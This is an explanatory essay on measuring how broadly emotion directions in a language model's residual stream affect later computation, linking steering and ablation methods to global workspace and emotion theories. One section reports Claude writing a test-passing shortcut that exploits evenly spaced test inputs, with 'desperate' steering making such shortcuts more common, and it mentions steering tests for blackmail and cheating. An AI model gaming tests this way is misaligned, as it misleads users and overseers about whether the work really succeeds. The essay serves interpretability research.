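# Measuring how widely an emotion direction influences a language model's later computation

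## What an emotion direction is and how a model could use it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists, and the last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Each list is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many directions in that space correspond to something a person can name, such as a famous bridge or the part of speech of a word. An emotion direction corresponds to an emotion concept, such as "calm" or "desperate".

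In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) described 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, and showed that changing the activity along such a direction changes the model's behaviour. This leaves open whether the influence reaches the output through a handful of later parts of the model or through thousands. The breadth of an intervention is the number of different parts, text positions or tasks it affects, as distinct from how strongly it affects any one of them.

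A model can represent an emotion concept without feeling the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results do not imply any subjective experience, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or the user.

### The residual stream and its components

Almost all current language models are transformers, and the usual way of describing their insides comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer contains an attention block, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which consists of many simple units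 called neurons. Heads, MLP blocks and single neurons all count as components here. Each one reads from the stream by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, and writes to the stream by adding its result. If x is the stream at the start of a layer, then

x′ = x + (sum of the heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + (output of the MLP block)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. The stream itself does no processing, which is why Elhage and colleagues call it a communication channel. What one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them removes it by writing the negative, and they saw hints that some heads and neurons do exactly that.

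A neuron works at a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, passes the sum through a nonlinear function that gives almost nothing when the sum is low, and writes some multiple of a fixed vector. An attention head, by contrast, moves information from one position to another. It has four fixed matrices, Q, K, V and O (for query, key, value and output), and for position i it computes

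match with position j: sᵢⱼ = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ)

weights: Aᵢⱼ = softmax of sᵢⱼ over all j, so that they are positive and sum to one

output at i: Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ O V xⱼ

Q and K determine which positions the head attends to, and V and O determine what information it copies from them. In models that generate text from left to right, a head can attend only to its own position and earlier ones, so each position can influence later positions but not earlier ones.

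A signal at one position can pass through the later layers at that position, or an attention head can copy it to a later position. In the second case, an emotion direction can change either what a head copies or which positions it attends to. The difference matters for tracing influence because, when one head copies what an earlier head has copied, the pair behaves like a single longer-range head, whereas a change in which positions a head attends to alters what other information it copies, including information unrelated to emotion.

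### Finding the directions

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words and 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour who wants to install a fence. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories of about a paragraph each for every pairing of emotion and topic, giving 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, speech, thoughts and circumstances. They then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer, averaging over all positions from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

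Let mₑ be the average for one emotion and m the average across emotions. The raw direction is the difference,

vₑ = mₑ − m

The subtraction removes whatever the stories share, such as being short fiction about people. It would also remove most of any signal the model has for emotion in general. The "desperate" direction therefore represents how desperate stories differ from the average emotional story.

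Finally, to control for confounds, the researchers collected activations on dialogues written to be free of emotion, computed the main axes along which these activations vary (the top principal components, enough to cover 50% of the variance), and projected those axes out of each vₑ. This reduced token-to-token noise, but the qualitative findings also held without it. Most of the paper's results use directions from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Other methods also produce directions, notably the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few active components, called SAE features, from a large learned set.

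A direction's activity at a token is the dot product of the residual stream with that direction. This activity depends more on meaning than on wording. For example, when a user reports having taken Tylenol and the prompts differ only in the dose, activity along "terrified" in the later layers is higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg. The directions are also local, meaning that they reflect the emotion relevant to the upcoming text. Sofroniew and colleagues found no direction that steadily tracks one character's mood through a conversation. They think the model may instead use attention to retrieve the emotion when it becomes relevant.

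One of their comparisons shows attention carrying information about emotion from earlier positions to later ones. Two prompts describe a marriage, one saying that things have lately been "really hard" and the other "really good", and both continue with the same sentence about an anniversary party. In that sentence, activity along the "happy" direction hardly differs between the prompts in early layers but differs substantially in late ones. The tokens there are identical, so the difference must have come from earlier positions, and only attention carries information between positions in a transformer.

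Two features of these directions complicate any measurement of breadth. First, they overlap. A single axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions accounts for 26% of the variation among them, so a push along "desperate" is partly a push along "afraid" and "miserable". Second, one emotion can have more than one direction. The researchers used dialogues to extract one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's, and the two directions for the same emotion are nearly at right angles. A measurement made on one could miss components that read the other.

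### Steering, ablation and the random control

The dot product shows that a direction is active, not that anything depends on it. For that one has to intervene. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs. With v scaled to length one,

h ← h + s · N · v

where h is the stream at the chosen layer and position, N is the average length (norm) of the stream at that layer over a large body of text, and s is the strength. A strength of 0.1 thus adds a vector one-tenth as long as a typical residual stream, and a negative strength pushes the other way. Sofroniew and colleagues used 0.5 when they tested the model's preferences between activities, and values between −0.1 and +0.1 when they tested for blackmail and cheating. Ablation removes the direction instead:

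h ← h − (h · v) v

The result has no component along v. Researchers also speak of ablating a component of the model, which means deleting its output from the sum. Steering tests whether extra activity is enough to cause an effect, while ablation tests whether the existing activity was needed for it. The answers can differ, for instance when the model has a second path to the same effect.

It is easy to choose the wrong steering strength. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model toward "hostile" while asking it to describe the activity of explaining science in simple terms. At a strength of 0.3 it insulted the reader but stayed on topic, and at 0.5 it produced only insults. They note that strong enough steering may just confuse the model. The same strength can also disrupt the model more for one emotion than for another. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language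 Models* (2026), which studied other emotion directions, steering toward joy left the text fluent, while steering toward anger produced garbled profanity. A count of affected components taken while the output was garbled would be high, but it would mostly measure damage caused by the steering.

Adding even a small vector to the residual stream disturbs nearly all later computation, whatever the vector's direction. According to Elhage and colleagues, an attention head typically works in a subspace with between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the stream. On average, the part of a randomly directed vector that lies in that subspace has a length equal to the square root of that ratio times the vector's full length, or between about a third and a tenth of it, so every head receives some of the vector. Transformers also rescale the stream before each block processes it, so an added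 vector shrinks all the other content. At strength 0.5, a vector at right angles to a stream of typical length shrinks the other content by about 11%; at 0.1, by half a percent.

The basic control is a random direction with no chosen meaning, added at the same strength, layers and positions as the direction being tested. If 900 of 1,000 later components change when the "desperate" direction is added and 880 change when random directions are added, the relevant figure for emotion is the difference of 20. A single random direction may happen to be unusual, so a set of them is a better control because it gives a range to compare against.

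Two studies of directions unrelated to emotion use this control, which helps show how much of a steered model's score is due to the direction itself. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT along a direction for explaining by analogy. This raised one of the model's behavioural scores to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found a proportionally smaller gap. Directions representing particular languages gave a score of 65.87 on a set of mathematics problems, against 62.43 for random vectors of equal length, and scored higher in 10 of 12 languages.

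Comparing an emotion direction with random directions can distinguish a meaningful direction from an arbitrary disturbance, but not an emotion from any other concept the model represents well. Sofroniew and colleagues say they are not suggesting that emotion concepts have a special status or are more strongly represented than others. Showing that emotion directions have unusually wide influence therefore also requires comparing them with directions for other concepts, such as hunger or a city, found by the same method.

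### Four things that "broad influence" can mean

Even with the controls in place, there are four different things to count, and a coding task from Sofroniew and colleagues helps distinguish them. Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, and one test required the function to handle 100,000 numbers in 0.0001 seconds, about five times faster than Python's built-in function. In the transcript they examined, activity along the "desperate" direction was low during the first attempt and rose as the tests failed. It rose most sharply when the model's reasoning turned to a shortcut that works only because the test lists happen to be evenly spaced, and it fell, not quite smoothly, once the tests had passed. Steering toward "desperate" made such shortcuts more common, so the direction does affect the outcome. We can assume that the direction is active at the tokens where the model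 processes the error message, and consider the components that come after.

The weakest sense of influence is *reception*, which means that a later component picks up the signal. For example, suppose an attention head attends to the error message while the model writes its next line of code. The head receives "desperate" if its matrices respond to that direction more than to matched random directions. The model's weights show whether a head could do this, but you have to run the model to find out whether the head attends to the error message in this particular transcript.

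A component may receive a signal and give no *response*, meaning that its output stays the same. A neuron whose weighted sum is far below its activation threshold stays inactive after a small push. Attention heads can also cancel a push. If an experimenter steers with the same vector at every position, the keys K xⱼ all shift by the same amount, and for a given i every match score sᵢⱼ rises or falls equally. Softmax ignores a constant added to all its inputs, so this shift does not change where the head attends (leaving aside rescaling and the encoding of position). Similarly, an emotion can be legible in a layer where adding more of it has little effect on the task at hand. The correlation between activity along "blissful" or "hostile" and the model's preferences is about the same at all the depths that Sofroniew and colleagues examined, but steering shifts the preferences strongly only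 in the middle layers.

*Relay* is whether the component passes the change on. Its altered output joins the stream, where other components may read it or a later one may cancel it. The output may also go straight to the final scores and only make certain words more likely. Emotion directions do have this direct effect, as when the "desperate" direction by itself raises the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". If a thousand neurons respond but only slightly change word choice, the direction's influence is wide but shallow. Three neurons that contribute to the choice between another honest attempt and a shortcut could matter much more.

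The most demanding sense is *use*, which requires a component to use the emotion content for its own task. The coding example might involve three processes: one that estimates whether another honest attempt is worth making, one that ranks possible shortcuts, and one that sets the tone of the code comments. If "desperate" lowers the estimate, moves riskier shortcuts up the ranking and makes the comments terser, each process has used the same content differently. If all three only become more active, the content has played no part, however many components respond. One test is to replace "desperate" with "calm" or "proud" at equal strength and check whether each process changes in a way that fits both the new emotion and its own task. This sense comes closest to what workspace theories of mind call global broadcast.

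A model can also use a direction at some points in its reply and not at others. In a second Anthropic paper from 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it detected. They added a direction for the word "lightning" while the model processed the user's message. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, but not earlier in its reply, so measuring only the start of the reply would have shown no effect. The experiment used a word direction rather than an emotion direction, and it tested only one task, naming a thought.

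## What theories of mind mean by global broadcast

The idea of global broadcast comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). In a lecture summarising Baars's model, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2026) explained that perception and thought rest on many specialised processors working in parallel, such as those for recognising faces or for spatial orientation. At any moment, a single coalition of processors sends its output to a workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the other processors. Baars et al. (2013) add that this architecture lets many specialised processes cooperate to resolve an ambiguity.

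Baars proposed global workspace theory as a theory of consciousness, but its claim about how information flows can be true of a system whether or not the system is conscious. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026) separates the claim about information flow from the claim about consciousness and assesses language models only on information flow. Measurements of how widely an emotion direction influences later computation are also evidence only about information flow.

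### Processors, competition and ignition

Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, proposed how the brain implements the theory. Their processors are modules, circuits that each handle one kind of input, run automatically and have little access to what other circuits compute. Workspace neurons have long axons that can link distant modules, and they are especially dense in the prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex. At least five kinds of circuit must take part in the workspace: perception, movement, long-term memory, attention, and evaluation, which gives the workspace's contents a positive or negative value based on past experience. Other circuits, possibly including those that control blood pressure, may never take part. "Global" therefore means reaching every module connected to the workspace, which is less than the whole brain.

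A content enters the workspace when attention amplifies the activity of the module that represents it. Workspace neurons send signals back to that module, and the module's output keeps them active in a self-sustaining loop. Contents compete because one active group of workspace neurons inhibits the rest. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call this sudden, self-amplifying entry ignition in a later commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and say it occurs about a quarter of a second after the stimulus. When a stimulus is at the threshold of awareness, some trials produce the full response and others very little, with few in between.

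The 2001 paper includes a small simulation that shows why activity can reach many processors without being broadcast. Processors pass activity forward along a chain, and one of them also has a two-way connection to a workspace. A short burst of input travels down the whole chain but barely activates the workspace. A slightly longer burst sets off long-lasting activity in both the workspace and the processors. The same number of processors would respond in both cases.

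Experiments on people show the same pattern. In one that Dehaene and Naccache (2001) describe, people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before each number appeared, the researchers flashed another one, so briefly and so closely masked by other images that nobody could see it. The hidden number still sped up the response, more so the closer it was to the visible one, and it produced measurable activity in the motor cortex. The brain had perceived the hidden number, processed its meaning and prepared a movement in response, all without the person becoming conscious of it.

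People could not use a hidden stimulus strategically. Merikle, Joordens and Stolz showed people the word RED or GREEN, then asked them to name the colour of a string of characters, which was either red or green. People are normally faster when the word and the colour match. The researchers made the two disagree on 75% of trials, so that seeing RED was a good reason to expect green. When people could see the word, they learned to exploit this and became faster on the mismatched trials. When the word was masked, they were still faster on the matching trials, which shows that it influenced their responses through an existing route even though they could not use it to apply the new rule.

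### Indicators for artificial systems

The best-known attempt to apply the theory to AI is a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors, which Simon and Long (2023), in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, introduced to a wider audience. It derives 14 indicator properties from several scientific theories of consciousness. Four come from workspace theory:

1. The system has multiple specialised subsystems (modules) that can operate in parallel.
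2. It has a workspace of limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck in the flow of information and requires a mechanism of selective attention.
3. Information in the workspace is available to all modules. This is the indicator for global broadcast.
4. Attention depends on the system's current state, so that the system can use the workspace to query one module after another during a complex task.

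The report concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. The group's follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), treats indicators as evidence that should change how likely we think a given system is to be conscious. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the follow-up sets out the method more formally and argues that it can accommodate theories on which running the right computation is not enough for consciousness.

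The third indicator is easy to satisfy on its own. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites a network of two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace, which meets the theory's functional criteria, so the number of recipients cannot define a broadcast. In a transformer, by contrast, thousands of later components can read whatever is in the residual stream. If that access were sufficient, everything in the stream would be a broadcast, from the meaning of a sentence to the number of characters in a line.

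The second indicator, limited capacity, rules this out. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* considers the residual stream of a standard transformer as a candidate workspace. It finds partial evidence for shared access but only weak evidence for a capacity limit, since nothing in the design restricts how many items the stream can hold at a time. A more plausible candidate is a small part of the stream, such as the J-space that Anthropic's researchers described later in 2026.

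Under the same preprint's more exact access requirement, several processes must be able to write to the workspace and several to read from it, and its contents must serve at least two distinct functions, such as planning and reporting. A variable that feeds only one function does not qualify, even if many components lie between it and that function. If the requirement is met, disrupting the workspace should impair several functions while leaving the processes that supply candidate contents largely intact.

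### Emotion as control of the whole system

Workspace theory gives emotion no special position. An emotion can enter the workspace like any other content, and the evaluation system is one of five systems that contribute to it. Several theories of emotion give it a system-wide role, but they start from a different problem: how a system with many goals can change what it is doing soon enough.

Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, treated the mind as a processor that does only a few things at once, guided by a hierarchy of goals. New goals can wait in a queue, but this is too slow for emergencies such as a stone flying towards you. Simon therefore added an interrupt mechanism that monitors more or less continuously for urgent conditions, then sets aside the current goals and installs new ones. The trigger can be a loud noise, an urgent bodily need or a memory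 that arouses anxiety. Simon argued that much of what we call emotional behaviour is the operation of this mechanism, and that it is usually adaptive, as when a trained soldier reacts to the sound of approaching aircraft. It becomes disruptive when an intense stimulus persists and keeps interrupting the person's response to it.

An interrupt can have very wide effects even if it acts directly only on the process that manages goals, because a change in goals also changes perception, memory and action.

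Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, proposed a signal that reaches the mind's processors directly. They distinguished emotion signals from propositional signals, whose internal structure represents something, such as a fact about the world, the name of a procedure or the result of a calculation. Emotion signals have no such structure and, Oatley and Johnson-Laird wrote, "do not denote anything." They spread through the system much as hormones do, turning some processors on and others off, and so put the whole system into one of a few modes. For example, if someone watching television alone in a house hears a door open, the fright interrupts the watching and puts the system into a mode of wary vigilance, without any central process first reasoning about burglars.

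Oatley and Johnson-Laird listed at least five basic modes (happiness, sadness, anxiety, anger and disgust) and supposed that each tends to inhibit the others. They defined an emotion's intensity partly by how much of the system is in the corresponding mode. Their theory is the only one discussed here on which a count of affected components would directly measure part of an emotion's intensity.

Cosmides and Tooby (2000) argue in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions* that an emotion is a program that coordinates other programs. Evolution equipped the mind with many specialised programs, and some of them interfere with one another, as sleeping does with running from a lion. Sznycer et al. (2017), restating the theory in *Adaptationism carves emotions at their functional joints*, write that a program that solves one adaptive problem well may be useless or harmful when it is activated in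 response to another. An emotion therefore has to turn some programs off, turn others on and adjust the rest.

Cosmides and Tooby's main example is the fear of being stalked at night. Hearing becomes more sensitive to faint rustling, which also causes more false alarms. Hunger and pain fade. You try to remember things like where that climbable tree was, a closet starts to look like a hiding place, and a specialised inference system works out whether the lion has seen you. These changes have little in common except that together they improve the chance of escape. Cosmides and Tooby define the state of fear by this configuration of changes, whether or not the person reports feeling afraid.

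The psychologist Klaus Scherer emphasises timing in his component process model, which he sketches and defends in *The dynamic architecture of emotion* (2009). In this model, a person evaluates an event through a sequence of checks, such as whether it matters to their goals and whether they can cope with it. The changing results of these checks cause motivation, bodily responses and expression to synchronise, according to Scarantino's introduction to an interview with Scherer in *The Component Process Model of Emotion, and the Power of Coincidences* (2015). These systems may all be active without emotion, but their changes become linked during an emotion.

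### Broadcast and modulation

These theories describe two different ways of influencing many processes at once. Broadcast makes one content available to many processes, each of which can use it for its own purpose. Modulation changes the way many processes run without giving them a content to work on. Suppose a process normally turns an input x into an output f(x). In a simple case of modulation by a signal m,

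output = g(m) · f(x)

where g(m) is a gain, so the process does the same job more strongly or more weakly. If the process instead receives a content c as a further input, then

output = f(x, c)

and the process can compute something different for each value of c. In a broadcast, many processes receive the same c but apply different functions to it. A process that plans a route uses "there is a lion by the river" to avoid the river, and one that composes speech uses it to warn somebody.

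The formulas do not sharply distinguish modulation from broadcast, since g(m) · f(x) is also a function of two inputs. In clear cases, though, a broadcast content can be any of a great many, whereas a modulating signal usually has few distinguishable values, often just more or less. A broadcast content can also combine with whatever task a process currently has, rather than having a fixed effect on that process as a modulating signal does.

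Something can affect many processes without being broadcast to them. When the supply voltage of a computer chip drops, transistors switch more slowly, so the drop affects every circuit on the chip. An engineer could estimate the voltage by timing any one circuit, which means that information about it is present everywhere. But the circuit that adds numbers cannot use that information. It only adds more slowly, and it makes mistakes if the voltage falls far enough.

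Suppose the chip also has a sensor that converts the voltage into a number that other processes can read. One process uses the number to dim the screen, another to save unfinished work, and a third to display a warning. The chip now broadcasts the voltage, although the sensor's reading adds very little to its total activity. The number of affected circuits hardly changes, because the voltage already affected all of them before the broadcast.

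Rescaling has a similar effect in a transformer. An attention head's match score multiplies a value computed from one position by a value computed from another. If steering at a strength of 0.5 shrinks the other content by 11% at both positions, the part of the score that comes from that content falls by about 20%. This happens in every head of that block and tends to spread attention more evenly, whatever the vector represents. Comparing with matched random directions removes this effect, but not modulation specific to an emotion, such as a learned tendency for "desperate" to make thousands of neurons slightly more active.

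Narrow influence also doesn't rule out broadcast. Broadcast makes a content available, but most processes may have no use for it at the moment. Knowing that it is Tuesday can affect whether a person puts the bins out, what they wear to work and which museum they visit, but it may affect nothing while they are peeling potatoes. Measuring only one task would show a narrow influence, so testing for broadcast requires keeping the content the same and changing the task.

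Neuromodulators are chemicals that a few small groups of neurons release across wide areas of the brain, and they regulate arousal, sleep and reward. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) argue that neuromodulator systems must act on workspace neurons in particular, since damage to the upper brainstem can cause coma even though some modules still respond to speech. Arousal therefore helps determine whether the workspace can operate, but it is not part of the workspace's contents. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) likewise distinguish the state of consciousness, meaning wakefulness or vigilance, from its contents.

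An emotion could play either role without the other. A nurse who notices that a patient is frightened can report it, remember it, plan around it and infer its cause while remaining calm. The concept of fear is then available to many of the nurse's mental processes but doesn't change how any of them runs. Similarly, a language model might use "afraid" to summarise a story, translate it and predict what a character does next, without becoming more or less cautious itself. Oatley and Johnson-Laird describe the reverse case, in which a speaker talks loudly and leans forward but does not experience anger until somebody asks about it. Cosmides and Tooby also think people can be in an emotional state without being aware of it. An emotion can also play both roles. For Oatley and Johnson-Laird, a full adult emotion typically combines a mode with a conscious evaluation of what has happened, and only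 the evaluation uses propositional signals.

It is unclear which role an emotion direction should have. Averaging over stories on 100 topics leaves a direction that represents which emotion is present but very little about its object, such as a lost job or a delayed flight. In that respect it resembles a pure mode signal, an emotion signal that denotes nothing. But the direction also represents a concept and raises the scores of words that name that concept, which a pure mode signal would not be expected to do.

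### What each theory requires of a network

None of these theories says anything about transformers, so the requirements below are translations. Each of them also needs the random-direction and other-concept controls.

| Theory | What has to change | Where | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Different processes each produce a result that fits the content, while competing contents lose influence | Every later process that could use the content, including at least two with different functions | Another content at the same strength |
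| Interruption | The model drops its current goal and takes up another | Possibly only the few components that control the goal | The same task without steering |
| Modes | Many components move together into one of a few states | A growing share of the network as the emotion gets stronger | Weaker steering, and steering toward two emotions at once |
| Synchronisation | The outputs of different systems become more correlated | Several systems with different functions | Passages on the same subject with little emotion |
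| Coordination | Some processes start, others stop and others change their settings, in a way that suits the situation | Many kinds of function, such as attention, memory and choice of goal | Other emotions at the same strength |

"Every later process" excludes earlier layers, because within one pass through the model a layer cannot influence the layers before it. What a late layer computes can reach the early layers only through the tokens the model goes on to write. The share of components affected should therefore be calculated only from those downstream of the intervention.

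A large count might be misleading if the direction works by interrupting the model's current goal. Suppose steering toward "desperate" changes 5,000 later components and makes the model give up an honest solution for a shortcut. Researchers could steer again while holding the few components that seem to control the goal at their unsteered values. If most of the 5,000 changes disappear, the direction's own influence was narrow and those changes followed from its effect on the goal, as Simon's theory would predict. If most remain, the direction reaches the changed components by other paths.

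Synchronisation calls for a different statistic from the count. Let e be the strength of the emotion, and suppose two components have outputs a·e and b·e, each plus independent noise. Their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is

a · b · variance of e

If an experimenter adds the same amount of "afraid" to every passage, the added amount doesn't vary, so it contributes nothing to the covariance between two outputs, even if both shift a great deal. An ordinary steering experiment could therefore change every component and still fail to detect synchronisation. A test of Scherer's idea has to vary the strength of steering from passage to passage, or use passages in which the emotion rises and falls naturally.

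Dehaene and Naccache (2026) suggest testing for ignition by presenting a stimulus at gradually increasing strengths and looking for a sudden jump in the workspace while earlier layers respond smoothly. Researchers could do the same by gradually strengthening an emotion direction. They would need to see many components jump at about the same strength, because a single neuron can jump due to its own threshold. Ignition is compatible with emotions in Claude varying continuously in intensity, because the theory requires only a content's entry into the workspace to be all-or-nothing. Its intensity can vary once it is there.

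Coordination is the hardest to tell apart from broadcast. If replacing "afraid" with "angry" changes attention, memory and choice of goal in different and appropriate ways, both theories predict the result. Their predictions differ for rules the system has never encountered. An experimenter could tell a model to answer in French if a passage is fearful and in German if it is angry, then swap one emotion direction for the other while the model reads the passage. A fixed set of responses to fear and anger would not include this rule. If the language of the answer follows the swap, and the same holds for other arbitrary rules across different tasks, the emotion content is available for general use, like the visible colour word and unlike the masked one.

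## Counting the later components that respond to an intervention

The simplest way to measure breadth is to steer along an emotion direction at one layer, record how much each later component's output changes, and count the components that change more than they do for matched random directions. If component c writes the vector a_c to the residual stream in an ordinary run and a_c′ in the steered run, its response is the length of the difference, averaged over many prompts:

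r_c = average of ‖a_c′ − a_c‖

Suppose an experimenter steers along "desperate" and then along 99 matched random directions, and counts a component as a responder if "desperate" changes it more than all 99 do. A direction with no special influence would pass this test at about 1% of components by chance, or about 100 components in a model with 10,000 later ones. A count of 130 would therefore be weak evidence of broad influence, while 3,000 would be strong evidence.

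The random directions should resemble the emotion direction in everything but meaning. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, built such controls for directions that represent concepts such as gender, wealth and sentiment. They averaged the differences between 30 random pairs of activations, which gives a direction that follows the usual spread of the model's activations but represents no concept. For emotion, an experimenter could shuffle the emotion labels on the stories and recompute the directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also rotated the stream toward each direction instead of adding to it:

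h ← cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · d

Here α is the angle of rotation and d is the part of the direction perpendicular to h, scaled to length one. The rotation preserves the stream's length and multiplies its existing content by cos α, whichever direction is used.

### The effective number of responders

Without the random comparison, the count would include nearly every later component, because blocks add to the stream without erasing what is there (an arrangement called a skip connection). If an experimenter adds a vector u just before layer 20, the stream entering layer 40 differs by

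u + (the changes in everything that layers 20 to 39 wrote)

Many of the changes that an intervention causes in later components have very little effect on the model's output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), researchers gradually moved a model's activations from those of one prompt to those of another. They also tracked each neuron's gate, which controls how much signal the neuron passes on. The output typically switched only once, while hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign.

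Comparing with random directions removes the arbitrary part of the count, but a component that barely passes the threshold still counts as much as one that changes enormously. The effective number of responders takes size into account:

N_eff = (Σ r_c)² / Σ r_c²

If k components respond equally and the rest do not respond, N_eff equals k. If one component accounts for nearly the whole response, N_eff is close to 1. Doubling every response does not change N_eff. The following example has two directions and eight later components.

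| | Responses | Total | Count | Sum of squares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 256 / 64 = 4 |
| Direction B | 8, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 8 | 74 | 256 / 74 ≈ 3.5 |

Direction B is twice as broad as direction A by the raw count but slightly narrower by the effective number, because a single component accounts for half of B's total response.

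A faint response spread over many components can inflate the effective number. Suppose 10 components respond with a strength of 10 and the other 9,990 with a strength of 0.1. The total is 1,099 and the sum of squares is about 1,100, so N_eff is also about 1,100, although only 10 components respond strongly. The experimenter therefore has to subtract the average response to matched random directions from each r_c first, setting negative results to zero. If that average is 0.1 everywhere, N_eff falls to 10. In real data some noise remains after the subtraction. Repeating the calculation on a few random directions left out of that average shows how large an N_eff noise alone produces.

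The count also depends on what is treated as one component. If a thousand neurons change within one MLP block, that could count as one component or a thousand, so a comparison between two directions or two models has to use the same unit.

### Direct and total effects

A component may respond to the added direction itself or to another component's response to it. An ordinary steering run measures the total effect, which includes both. To isolate the direct effect on a component B, the experimenter records every component's output in a run without steering, then steers the model while freezing all the components between the steered layer and B at their recorded outputs. B then receives its unsteered input plus the added direction.

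The direct and total effects on a component can differ greatly. Suppose an earlier component A responds to a push of size 1 by writing 0.5, and a later component B's output changes by twice the push minus four times A's change. The direct effect on B is 2, but the total effect is 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. Counting total effects would miss B even though B reads the direction, while counting direct effects would miss any component that reads only what A wrote. The direct count indicates how many components read the direction, and the total count indicates how many components' outputs change. Because components are nonlinear, direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total.

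*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) separated such paths for directions unrelated to emotion, using vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. The researchers added the vectors just before the last layer, sometimes to the input of only one attention head and sometimes to all heads but one. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the vector only to one head's V input, which determines what the head copies, recovered all of the gain that came through attention. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers found no single source with the same method, perhaps because several heads contributed jointly or because the vector bypassed attention. So similar improvements in two models can depend on very different numbers of components.

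*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examined directions that make a model refuse requests. A head's attention weights sum to one, so when an experimenter adds the same vector u at every position, the head adds O V u to its output regardless of where it attends, ignoring rescaling. Here V and O are the head's value and output matrices. The researchers translated these added vectors into words and found many related to refusal and harm. But some heads added the opposite of the intended concept, so a count of responding heads would include some that work against the effect.

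An added direction can also change form on its way through the model. A component that reads "desperate" might write a lower estimate of whether another honest attempt is worth making, which would lie along a different direction. To test for this, an experimenter can steer at layer 20 and then, at layer 30, return the stream's activity along the direction v to its ordinary value at every position:

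h ← h − ((h − h₀) · v) v

where h₀ is the stream at the same layer and position in the ordinary run. If the later responses disappear, components after layer 30 were still reading "desperate" itself. If they persist, the layers in between had already passed the effect on in another form. Repeating the test at different layers shows where the conversion happens.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) provides evidence of such a conversion for concept directions. The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B to report when someone had steered it, then injected a concept at layer 28 and followed the resulting change in the stream to layer 41. The change rotated toward a direction shared by all concepts. Its cosine similarity with that direction (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) rose from about 0.2 to about 0.75, with no jump at any single layer. Injecting the original concept vector at layer 41 gave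 a detection probability of only 0.33, compared with 0.31 for random noise of the same length, but injecting a prediction of the rotated change did trigger detection. Ablating heads made almost no difference, so the conversion seems to involve many components without depending on any one of them.

### Compensation, normalisation and flat regions

Ablation can make a component or direction look less important than it is, because later layers may offset the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another often compensated, and that each ablation affected only a small number of later layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for single heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. Many heads in the later layers showed partial compensation.

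*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) breaks the compensation into parts. The researchers removed attention heads that retrieve an answer from earlier in the text, and compared the heads' normal contribution to the answer (D) with the loss that actually followed (H):

D − H = R + B + N

The model's recovery after losing heads has three parts. R comes from heads that normally suppress copied answers and do so less after the removal. B is the extra contribution from all other heads and MLP blocks. N comes from the final normalisation, which rescales the stream before the model computes its scores. When the researchers removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits (the units of the final scores), and B supplied 0.51 of that. When they removed twenty or more, B was at least twice as large as R.

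*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of this apparent repair comes from heads that always cancel part of another head's output, whether or not the model is damaged. Suppose head A contributes 10 to the right answer and head B always writes −0.4 times whatever A writes. Removing A also removes B's −4, so the loss is 6 instead of 10. The difference of 4 looks like repair, even though the rule B follows hasn't changed. On a standard task in which a model works out which of two people receives an object, all seven heads that followed the proposed law behaved like B.

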